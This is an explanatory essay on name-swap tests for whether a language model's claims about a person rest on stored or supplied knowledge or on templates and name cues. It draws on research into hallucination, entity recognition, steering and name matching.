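# Name swaps as a test of whether a language model's claims about people are grounded

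## What a name swap tests

A name swap tests what a large language model's claims about a person are based on. The tester changes only the person's name in a prompt, then compares the model's responses to the two versions.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have information about where Lindgren, a children's author, came from, or it may have none and treat a Swedish-sounding name as a sign of a Swedish birthplace. The output is the same in both cases, so the correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model has information about Lindgren.

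Correct answers that may not reflect knowledge of the subject are common. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older model, completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of these completions likely relied on surface cues, and that 365 of the 1,209 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the facts.

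### Where a claim can come from

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible word is to come next. It adds one word, then repeats the step with the longer text. The model learns to do this through training rather than from rules written by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this training encourages models to make things up, because they must always guess the next word. Further training teaches chatbots to decline when they lack an answer, but it doesn't always work.

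Information about a person can reach a model's output from two sources. *Stored knowledge* is information held in the weights from training (called "parametric knowledge" in the literature). *Supplied text* is a passage in the prompt that the model is meant to answer from (called "context"). *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same answer can come from either source. In its example, models read a one-sentence document and then name the capital of France. If the document gives Paris as the capital, the answer is "Paris". If the document is about Canada, the answer is still "Paris", this time from stored knowledge, so a document can support an answer that did not come from it. If the document falsely gives Tokyo, and the instructions tell the model to prefer a relevant document to its own knowledge, the answer is "Tokyo".

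A *grounded claim* is one the model makes because of information, stored or supplied, about the particular person named. A *template claim* is one it would make about almost anyone whose name filled the same slot in the same prompt. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Adam Doe was born in", which a model may complete with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in" in its training text, rather than because of any information about Adam Doe. (Philosophers also use "grounding" for the larger question of whether a model's words connect to the world at all, which is not at issue here.)

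Some claims fit neither description. A model may assume that Kye Ji-Su is a South Korean citizen because of how the name looks. A *name cue* is information like this, such as likely nationality, sex or age, that the model takes from the form of a name without knowing who the person is. A claim based on a name cue depends on the name, not the person, which makes it awkward to test by changing names.

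Asking a model what it knows, though simpler than a name swap, may not reveal what it has stored. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured what 36 recent models store about 4,685 people, tools and other entities, then asked the models which of two names they recognized better. A model's rankings correlated with how widely known a name was across all 36 models (about 0.6) but had almost no correlation with the measurements of that model alone (about 0). Afendulev and colleagues had better results asking models where a particular answer came from. In their simple setting, the models mostly named the expected source, but the researchers do not claim that such reports are reliable in general.

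### Grounded does not mean true

For years researchers tested a model's knowledge by its completions alone. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, in which a model that correctly completes "The capital of Germany is" counts as knowing the fact. The paper compares it with philosophical definitions that are stricter about luck. Crispin Sartwell and Robert Nozick both deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, Sartwell because a guess is not a belief and Nozick because it has no justification.

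A guess lacks the right history. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two occurrences of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One comes from a calibrated laboratory test, and the other from a model that has no access to the sample and produces the sentence because such numbers suit that kind of document. Both are true under the same conditions, and the model's sentence may happen to be right. A claim can therefore be true or false whether or not it is grounded.

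| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded claim** | "Basketball", as Michael Jordan's sport | A famous image-recognition paper, credited to Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it |
| **Template claim** | "Hard-working", about someone who does in fact work hard | "01-01", as the birthday of Adam Kalai, who was born in autumn |

The Karpathy example comes from Anthropic's researchers, who examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in their Transformer Circuits Thread. When asked for one paper by Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy works on deep learning and this is a well-known deep learning paper, so the researchers interpreted the answer as a reasonable guess based on the model's real but partial memory of him.

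A model's guess at Kalai's birthday is based on much less information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model would answer the same prompt with a date for almost anybody, and the particular date seems to be random. Their other example is harder to classify. Three chatbots gave three wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation, but every title was about machine learning or algorithms, which the question hadn't mentioned. The models apparently got the field right and invented the rest.

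Even "basketball" is only partly grounded. The Anthropic researchers found two routes to it inside the model. One depended on Michael Jordan. The word "sport" in the question triggered the other, which made the model more likely to name some sport. Grounding comes in degrees, so the two rows of the table are a simplification.

Li and Shi's own measure counts only the top left cell. They credit a model with recognizing someone when it states a specific fact that is true only of that person, that nobody could guess, and that does not follow from the prompt. Generic praise does not count, and neither does a nationality or employer that can be inferred from the name, so invented people score almost zero (0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1). This measures recognition well, but it requires a reference answer for every person. A name swap does not, since it only compares two outputs, but it can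 at best distinguish the rows of the table, not the columns.

### The inference and its weak points

The reasoning behind the test fits in three lines:

1. The swap changes who the prompt is about, and changes nothing else.
2. A grounded claim depends on who the prompt is about.
3. Therefore a claim that survives the swap was not grounded.

The argument is valid, but both premises are doubtful. The premise that the swap changes "nothing else" is false whenever the two names carry different cues. Replacing Kye Ji-Su with Astrid Lindgren, for example, changes the apparent nationality as well as the person. This does not weaken the conclusion, because if a claim survives a bigger change than the tester intended, the case against its being grounded is no weaker. It does undermine the converse, which testers also want to use, that a claim which disappears was grounded. The three lines do not establish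 that. It would follow only if the name could affect the claim solely through information about the person, and if the output did not vary by itself, as Kalai's birthday did with no swap.

The other doubtful premise is that a grounded claim depends on who the prompt is about. The same fact may be true of both people, or the model may have another way of producing the same words. In either case, a grounded claim can survive the swap.

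The Lindgren case shows both problems. If a tester swaps in a Korean name, the model will probably stop answering "Sweden", whether it had information about the author or guessed from the sound of the name. If the tester swaps in an unknown person whose name sounds just as Swedish, the model may well still answer "Sweden", again on either explanation, because the new name suggests Sweden even if the original answer didn't depend on that cue. The result would settle much only if the model stopped answering "Sweden" for the equally Swedish name. A tester would do better to ask for something the name doesn't suggest, such as the title of a book.

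The test can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a verdict of "grounded" on a claim that is not grounded, as when "South Korea" disappears along with the name Kye Ji-Su and the tester concludes that the model knows of that person. A *false negative* is a verdict of "template" on a claim that is grounded, as when the model has stored Lindgren's birthplace but "Sweden" survives the swap anyway.

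A claim can be grounded in this sense and still be false. Anthropic's researchers in effect ran a swap on the Karpathy question when they asked the same model for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The model replied that it could not confidently name one. The ImageNet claim disappeared when the name changed, so the test classifies it as grounded. If the researchers' reading is right, that result is a true positive, even though the claim itself is false.

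### The experiment that a swap stands in for

The ideal test would keep the name and change the facts. Suppose Lindgren had been born in Norway, every newspaper and encyclopedia had said so, and the model had learned from those texts instead. If the model then wrote "Norway", its original "Sweden" depended on the facts about Lindgren, but if it still wrote "Sweden", something else produced the word.

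Philosophers call this sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* defines a belief that *p* as sensitive if and only if, were *p* false, the person would not believe it. Nozick made this a condition on knowledge in 1981. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the exact version, in which someone knows *P* by method *M* only if, were *P* false, they would not believe *P* by *M*. Specifying the method is useful here because a model may have two routes to "Sweden", one through the person and another through the name.

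Most epistemologists now reject the sensitivity condition. The best-known objection is that, under this condition, a man can know that he has hands but can't know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon. This counts against sensitivity as part of the definition of knowledge, but it matters less if the aim is only to find out what a given output depends on.

Nobody can change Lindgren's birthplace, but researchers can change what a model learns from. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did so with whole documents. For each of three collections of text they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that any given document *x* was in the training data of some models and missing from that of the others. They then computed

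mem(*x*) = (average accuracy on *x* of models trained with it) − (average accuracy on *x* of models trained without it).

A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two stock-market notices that were nearly identical apart from the company, dates and prices scored about 0.036, because a model that had never seen one of them could predict most of it from similar notices. This is another form of the template claim, which the researchers could identify here by removing the information from the training data. But the method removes only one document at a time, so a much-repeated fact about a famous author would also score low, because many other documents would still contain it. Testing a claim about a person this way would require removing everything written about them and training the model again.

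Changing the prompt takes far less compute than changing the model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, leave the model unchanged and check whether a continuation that is likely after its original opening is also likely after many unrelated openings. They give the example of "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by", which may be likely only because it is common. By this measure, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual criterion would label as memorized in the largest models they tested were merely common.

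They also compared their shortcut with the retraining measure on 50 pairs of openings and continuations, and found a correlation of 0.71. The squared correlation is about 0.5, so the shortcut accounts for about half of the variation in the retraining measure. That makes it useful for sorting many outputs but weak evidence about any single one. They replaced whole openings rather than just names, so the figure doesn't directly apply to name swaps.

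A name swap is a similar proxy. It changes only the person's name, leaving the person, the facts and the model's weights the same. If a model has stored a false claim about Lindgren, the claim will disappear when her name is replaced, just as a true one would. The ideal experiment would distinguish the two, because only the true claim would change when the facts did.

### Stored knowledge or supplied text

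Testers put the same operation to two different uses, and a good result in one can be a bad result in the other.

The three-line argument above is well suited to testing whether a claim rests on stored knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a current method, which is to take a real factual question and replace the person, place or work it asks about with a fictional name of the same type, keeping every other word. The model can have no real-world facts about the new name, so an answer specific to the original should disappear, ideally replaced by "I don't know."

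When a model is given a passage, a name swap tests whether it answers from that passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) takes passages that contain the answer to a question, replaces that answer with another name or term of the same type from a bank of 76,953, and treats the replacement as the new correct answer. Here the model's answer should change to the replacement. If the model still gives the original answer, it has not taken it from the altered passage.

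The desired result changes again when the tester swaps the name of the person the passage describes. Suppose a passage states that Maria Keller ran a clinic in Lyon for ten years, and the tester changes her name to Anna Brandt everywhere in the passage and the question. The model should now write that Brandt ran a clinic in Lyon for ten years, because a grounded claim follows the passage, which now gives the same information about Brandt. A tester who applied the rule for stored knowledge would record a false negative for every claim the model had correctly taken from the passage.

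If the person in the passage is famous, the model can draw on both the passage and its stored knowledge. Claims that disappear when the name is changed probably came from stored knowledge or from a cue in the name. Claims that the model also makes under the new name may come from the passage, but they may equally be template claims. To tell these two apart, the tester has to change what the passage says about the person as well as the name.

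## How a model gets from a name to a claim

A model that hasn't been given a text about a person can make a grounded claim about them only if their name leads it to information stored in its weights. Template claims don't need this link, and models learn to make them first.

### Learning about invented people

This order is hard to observe in a commercial model, because nobody can list everything the model has read about a given author. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by inventing people. Adapting a method of Allen-Zhu and Li, they generated 64,000 individuals, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program chose the attributes at random, so the names give no clues to them. Other experiments with similar synthetic people add a clue by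 correlating surnames with an attribute.

Each biography has six sentences in random order, one per attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The name and the kind of attribute always come before the value, so the model can reliably predict "Shanghai" only if it has stored where this person was born. The researchers prepared 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they kept five patterns out of training and used them for testing, so a model that had only memorized whole sentences would fail.

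They then trained an eight-layer model with 44 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and measured its predictions throughout training. In a very short first phase, the model learned general statistics, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, and this plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to connect particular people with their attributes only in a third phase. The same three phases appeared when the researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate and even the basic architecture.

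During the plateau, every claim the model makes about a person is a template claim. The model assigns nearly the same probabilities to possible birthplaces for James Frida Zhu as for anyone else, so a name swap would barely change them.

How often a person appears in the training data also affects how well the model learns their attributes. In one variant with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. After training, the model correctly predicted the celebrities' attributes but only about half of everyone else's. A model can therefore make a grounded claim about one person and guess about another, even when the sentence pattern is the same.

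### The no-knowledge baseline

To tell when the third phase begins, Zucchet and colleagues needed to know how well a model could do with no information about individuals. They measured performance by *loss*, which is −ln *p* when the model gives probability *p* to the correct value. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and rises as *p* falls.

Suppose a model has learned that there are 200 universities, all equally common, but nothing about who attended which. It can do no better than give each a probability of 1/200, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. In general the lowest average loss without individual knowledge is the *entropy* of the attribute, −Σ *p* ln *p* over its possible values. For *n* equally likely values this is simply ln *n*. The researchers' lists of values give these figures:

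| Attribute | Possible values | Lowest loss without knowledge of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 74,400 (200 years × 12 months × 31 days) | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |
| **Average** | | **6.8** |

The average is the *no-knowledge baseline*. A model whose average loss is below 6.8 must have stored something about particular people.

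That inference depends on the names carrying no cues about birthplace. For a real person such as Astrid Lindgren, a fair baseline would be the loss of a model that predicts from the distribution of birthplaces among people with similar-sounding names, but there is no list from which to get that distribution.

### Confident answers about strangers

Ideally, a model's loss would return to the baseline when the model is given a name it hasn't been trained on. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with 16,000 invented people whom they had excluded from the training data. Shortly after the plateau ended, the model's loss on these people rose above the baseline, so its predictions were worse than those of a model with no information about any individual.

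The cause is overconfidence. If the model gives 90% probability to one wrong university and divides the rest equally among the other 199, the correct one gets about 0.05%. The loss is then 7.6, versus 5.3 for an even spread. These confident errors appeared together with knowledge of individuals, and the researchers suggest that they may be a counterpart of accurate recall in current models. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people from its training data, so its confidence is some indication of whether a claim is grounded.

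This result suggests another way the test can produce false positives. If the model confidently names different universities for two strangers, its claim changes with the name even though it has no information about either person. The experiment measured confidence, not how the answers varied between strangers, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers also don't determine which people in the training data influence the model's answers about people who aren't in it.

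### The path from a name to a stored fact

A model processes text in pieces called tokens, and a full name is usually several tokens long. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. Two operations make most of these updates. *Attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Feed-forward layers* work on one token at a time and behave much like a lookup table.

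Zucchet and colleagues summarize earlier research on how these operations retrieve a fact. For a prompt such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of", the steps are as follows:

1. Early attention combines the tokens of the name at the last one, "Zhu".
2. Feed-forward layers use the combined name as a key and add stored information about the person to the state at that token. This can include the university and employer as well as the birthplace.
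3. Later attention selects the attribute that fits "native of" and moves it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar path in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They ran the model on two matching prompts, one with a name it could recall facts about and one with a name it couldn't. They then copied parts of the internal state from the first run into the second, one component at a time, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, uses the same kind of copying. The procedure resembles a name swap inside the model.

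A model can skip most of this path when it produces a template claim. After the words "native of", a city is likely to come next no matter whose name came before. In the synthetic experiments, the model at first paid little attention to the name when predicting an attribute and relied on the words that indicated which attribute was coming. Attention to the name grew during the plateau, while the loss hardly changed.

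Zucchet and colleagues tested whether learning this attention pattern caused the delay by training a new model with attention patterns taken from different points in an earlier model's training. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau. When they came from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with an untrained model's patterns, probably because the early patterns directed attention away from the name. This is fairly direct evidence that a model has to learn to use the name before it can store much about the people.

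### What the model does when it finds nothing

Developers usually follow the main training with *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model about new people. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new individuals, its performance on the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning works better for shaping what a model does when it lacks a fact.

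Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuning a model on questions beyond its knowledge teaches it a "blind guess", the response that works best on average across all such questions. The model then gives that response whenever a new question is unfamiliar. Their evidence came from Llama 2 7B, which is now several generations old.

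They tested the idea on four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly among A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved toward an even split between B and C.

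The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model on short trivia questions and replaced the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned to questions at random, and its use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment the model received +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined.

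Kang and colleagues also had models write biographies, but there they studied the fallback behavior of a different component. They used a *reward model*, a second model that scores the writer's output during training. A reward model can itself lack the knowledge to check a claim, and its scores then drift toward a default too. The researchers compared one whose default was too generous with one whose training examples had taught it to give unfamiliar claims low scores:

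| Training of the biography writer | Share of facts that were true |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on existing biographies | 0.47 |
| Further training with the ordinary reward model | 0.53 |
| Further training with the cautious reward model | 0.64 |

The last model improved mainly by writing fewer false facts. It wrote about as many true ones as the model trained with the ordinary reward model. But these scores measure truth, not grounding, so template claims that happen to be true of the person also count as correct.

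### Recognizing a name

To decline to answer at the right times, a model must have some internal signal that distinguishes names it has information about from names it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal with a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

They collected basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and asked Gemma 2 to complete facts about each. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, because a model can correctly guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or get the few facts they asked about wrong for an entity it does know.

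Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. Both kinds worked across all four entity types and were clearest in the middle layers. One unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "Wilson Brown" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men", while its known-entity counterpart responded to "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". One extra letter in a famous name could be enough to make the model treat it as unknown.

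The researchers then tested whether these features affect behavior by *steering* the model, which means adding a feature to its internal state as it runs. They added each feature at about twice the magnitude of the state itself. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every time. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

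Some attention components that retrieve attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering the model by adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, even for known names. Recognition therefore seems to influence whether the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it refuses to answer.

When the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the features changed that tendency only slightly.

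### A recognized name without the fact

Anthropic's researchers traced how name recognition affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or refuses. This was the model they had asked about papers by Karpathy and Batson. They compared a question about Michael Jordan's sport with the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name.

In a conversation with a user, this model declines to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features are active for nearly any question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Batkin's name leaves this default in place, so the model apologizes. Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "basketball".

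When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical". Other interventions failed, including activating the unfamiliar-name features to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The successful interventions were generally much stronger than the model's ordinary activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

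The same mechanism helps explain the invented Karpathy paper. Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-entity and known-answer features, which prevented a refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it had for Batson.

A model may be more likely to make a false specific claim about a partly known person than about a complete stranger. The person's name is familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", but the model may only have information about their profession or field.

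### Testing the recognition account

Later work supports the existence of recognition signals but casts doubt on the idea that one feature acts as a switch. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering experiment on the smaller Gemma 2 model with 400 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But this pushed the feature far beyond any value it had taken on ordinary prompts. When they set the feature near the top of its normal range, and only at the name, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

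Another of their experiments used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. The common name gives the model better access to its stored facts, but this feature does not account for the difference.

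Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap. They could perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, most of them places and other non-human subjects, using the internal state of the same Gemma 2 model. Yet when they amplified one feature that responded to unrecognized names, by up to 50 times, the model refused just as often. An internal signal that distinguishes two groups of names does not necessarily determine how the model responds to them.

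These results are consistent with the broad account, since unfamiliar names do make refusals more likely, but they weaken the claim that researchers have isolated the cause. Extreme steering mainly shows what can change a model's behavior, which may differ from what normally changes it.

### Newer models

Recognition signals also appear in newer open models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models from four families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every family, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state distinguished real names from invented ones. For the largest model in each family, the classifier scored the real name higher in 86% to 93% of random pairs of one real and one invented name.

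Part of that success may come from cues in the names themselves. A classifier given only letter patterns reached 79%. The internal states evidently contain more than spelling, but some of the apparent recognition could come from a name's resemblance to real Polish names.

The families differed far more in how they used the signal. Among the largest models, only Gemma 4 12B ever refused to answer. The other three gave 1,600 answers each, even about invented people. Gemma 4 refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka interprets this difference as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to any effect of missing knowledge.

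Steering could override that policy. Moving Gemma 4's internal state toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving it toward "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of them. The test used 42 athletes in each of the three groups (well-known, obscure and invented). Because it changed the state throughout the answer, it doesn't establish how the unaltered model decides, and the same limitation applies to the Gemma 2 result.

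Li and Shi found a similar split among their 36 models. Some often replied "unknown" to obscure names, while others always produced a confident-looking biography. Whether a model refuses is therefore a weak guide to how much it has stored.

Refusal can even depend on a cue in the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 general-knowledge questions to Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. When Kazei steered the model away from refusing, most of its refusals became invented answers, while its originally correct answers stayed correct. In this model, at least, the tendency to refuse is largely separate from the stored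 facts.

### What a refusal hides in a name swap

This separation affects how a tester should read a swap. Suppose a model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan but apologizes when the name is changed to Michael Batkin. The apology shows that the model treats the two names differently. But it would have replaced a template claim too, and the tester still doesn't know what the model would have said about Batkin if it had answered.

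The comparison between Karpathy and Batson has the same weakness. The model might default to the ImageNet paper for any machine learning researcher, and its refusal to answer about Batson would have hidden that default. A tester could distinguish such a default from partial knowledge of Karpathy by preventing the refusal and checking which title the model gives for Batson.

Anthropic's researchers got an answer about Batkin without altering the model's internals. They removed the conversational format and had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a sentence about the sport he plays, and it wrote "Pickleball". One completion can't show how often the model would choose each sport, but unlike the apology, it gives the tester a claim to compare with "basketball".

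## Building and scoring a swap

A single completion, such as "Pickleball" for Michael Batkin, is one draw from many possible answers. To find out whether a claim depends on the person, a tester needs many draws for many names and a way to compare them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original prompt a few times and choose the claims to test.
2. Find every expression in the prompt that refers to the person, including pronouns and titles.
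3. Choose replacement names and write a version of the prompt for each, changing all of those expressions.
4. Run every version many times, including the original, with the same settings and a new conversation each time.
5. For each name, work out the share of outputs that make the claim, in whatever words.
6. Compare the share for the original name with the shares for the replacements, and check that the difference exceeds the variation that occurs without a swap.

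The tester has to run the original prompt again in step 4 because the outputs from step 1 are biased evidence. The tester chose the claim because it appeared in those outputs.

### Finding every mention

The question "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" mentions Lindgren once, but a supplied text about her might also call her "Lindgren", "Astrid", "Mrs. Lindgren" and "she". *Faithfulness-QA* replaces every occurrence of one string, ignoring capitalization. Applied to a person's name, this search would miss most of these expressions and leave a text that seems to describe two people.

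Linguists call the task of finding all expressions that refer to the same person *coreference resolution*. Software can do it, but Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, avoided such software because it may itself be biased. They started from 683 newswire articles in which human annotators had already marked who each expression referred to. They then replaced first names, pronouns and titles to make people read as male or female, producing 20 versions of each article. They kept the surnames, which is reasonable in a study of gender, but a test of grounding would need to replace those too, since "Lindgren" alone may be enough to identify the author.

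If a tester uses software to find the expressions that refer to the same person, it should run on the original text, before the swap. *What's in a Name?* (2020) replaced people's names throughout documents and checked whether a system built on BERT, an early language model, still grouped the expressions in the same way. The groups stayed the same in only 13% of cases, and in one document a single swap changed almost 17 of them. Newer systems are probably more stable, but running the software first takes no extra work.

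Short forms of names also need care because they can be ambiguous. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Obama", which can mean Barack or Michelle depending on the passage. *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (2019) uses simple rules to replace names consistently. It takes the longest name in each group of expressions that refer to the same person. If that name is one word, it treats the word as a surname. Otherwise, it replaces the last word with another surname and the first word with a first name of the same sex.

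Details other than a name can also identify a person. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) changed both the names on résumés and the matching email addresses. If a prompt mentions that the person wrote *Pippi Longstocking*, the model can identify Lindgren under any name.

### Five kinds of replacement

What a changed claim means depends on what the replacement name has in common with the original:

| Replacement | Example for Astrid Lindgren | What stays the same | What changes |
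|---|---|---|---|
| Another well-known person | Agatha Christie | The model has information about the person | The person and most name cues |
| Matched replacement | Margit Sandell | Name cues | The person |
| Random unknown name | Tomás Arriaga | The prompt still contains a name | The person and the name cues |
| Placeholder | "this person" | The sentence pattern | There is no name at all |
| Alias | Astrid Ericsson, her birth name | The person | The wording of the name |

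Swapping in another well-known person helps separate facts about the original person from things the model writes about anybody famous. If "beloved by generations of readers" survives the change to Christie, it may be a template for successful authors. A famous replacement also makes a refusal less likely, because the model recognizes both names. The tester has to choose someone for whom the claim is false, since two famous people can share a fact. Selma Lagerlöf would be a poor choice for testing "Sweden", because she was Swedish too.

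A *matched replacement* is a name that carries the same cues as the original but belongs to someone the model does not know. This swap comes closest to removing only information about the original person, so a claim that disappears probably depended on that information. A random unknown name also removes the cues, so comparing the results for random and matched names shows how much the cues contribute by themselves.

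A placeholder shows what the model produces from the sentence pattern alone, without a name. Placeholders work better when the model is continuing a sentence, because a chatbot asked where "this person" was born may ask who is meant. They also change more than the name. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) replaced expressions in texts with single pronouns and then had to add filler because the texts had become shorter. Invented strings have a similar drawback. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which tested search systems, points out that changing "Emily" to "Zephyrox" also changes whether the text contains a recognizable name.

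An *alias swap* changes the name but keeps the person, so a grounded claim should stay the same. If the model stops answering "Sweden" when "Astrid Lindgren" is replaced with "Astrid Ericsson", its answer depended on the wording of the name, although it may still have the fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia-12B, an older model, answered inconsistently for 23.7% of such pairs.

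### What has to match

A matched replacement for the name Astrid Lindgren should be a Swedish woman's name from the same era that is about as common. Margit fits better than a name that became popular in the 1990s, because a model may associate older names with older professions and events.

Even carefully matched names can differ in unintended ways. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used names to signal race and sex to models that screen job applicants, recommend credit and assess patients. They warn that such names also signal social class and familiarity, and that no test based on names can fully separate these signals. Using many replacement names doesn't remove the problem, but it prevents the peculiarities of one name from deciding the result.

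Names that look equivalent to a human reader can also be split differently by the model's *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. It may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida voter records through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were in all 12.

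Whether a tokenizer keeps a name whole depends partly on the group that uses the name. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 49.8% of men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of women's. After adjusting for frequency and length, men's names had 3.36 times the odds of being a single token that women's names had. Names associated with Black Americans had 0.42 times the odds of names associated with White Americans. A tester who matches names on frequency and length may therefore still compare a one-token name with a three-token name.

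It is less clear how much the number of tokens in a name affects a model's answers. Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names with similar frequency, length, sex and ethnic association, in which one name was a single token and the other was two or three. They measured how much probability the middle layers of three models gave to adjectives suited to a task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant. On average, these adjectives got about two to three percentage points more probability with the single-token names. In the models' final output, this advantage was smaller for fellowships and reversed for hiring and clinical assessment. They also couldn't observe how often each name had appeared in the models' training data, so they don't claim that token count caused the difference.

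However, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.2 million pairs of names in résumé summaries and found that a difference in the number of letters had no effect on the chance of a large change in wording. The results don't contradict each other, because names with the same number of letters can have different numbers of tokens. Counting tokens takes seconds when the tokenizer is public, so a tester may as well do it.

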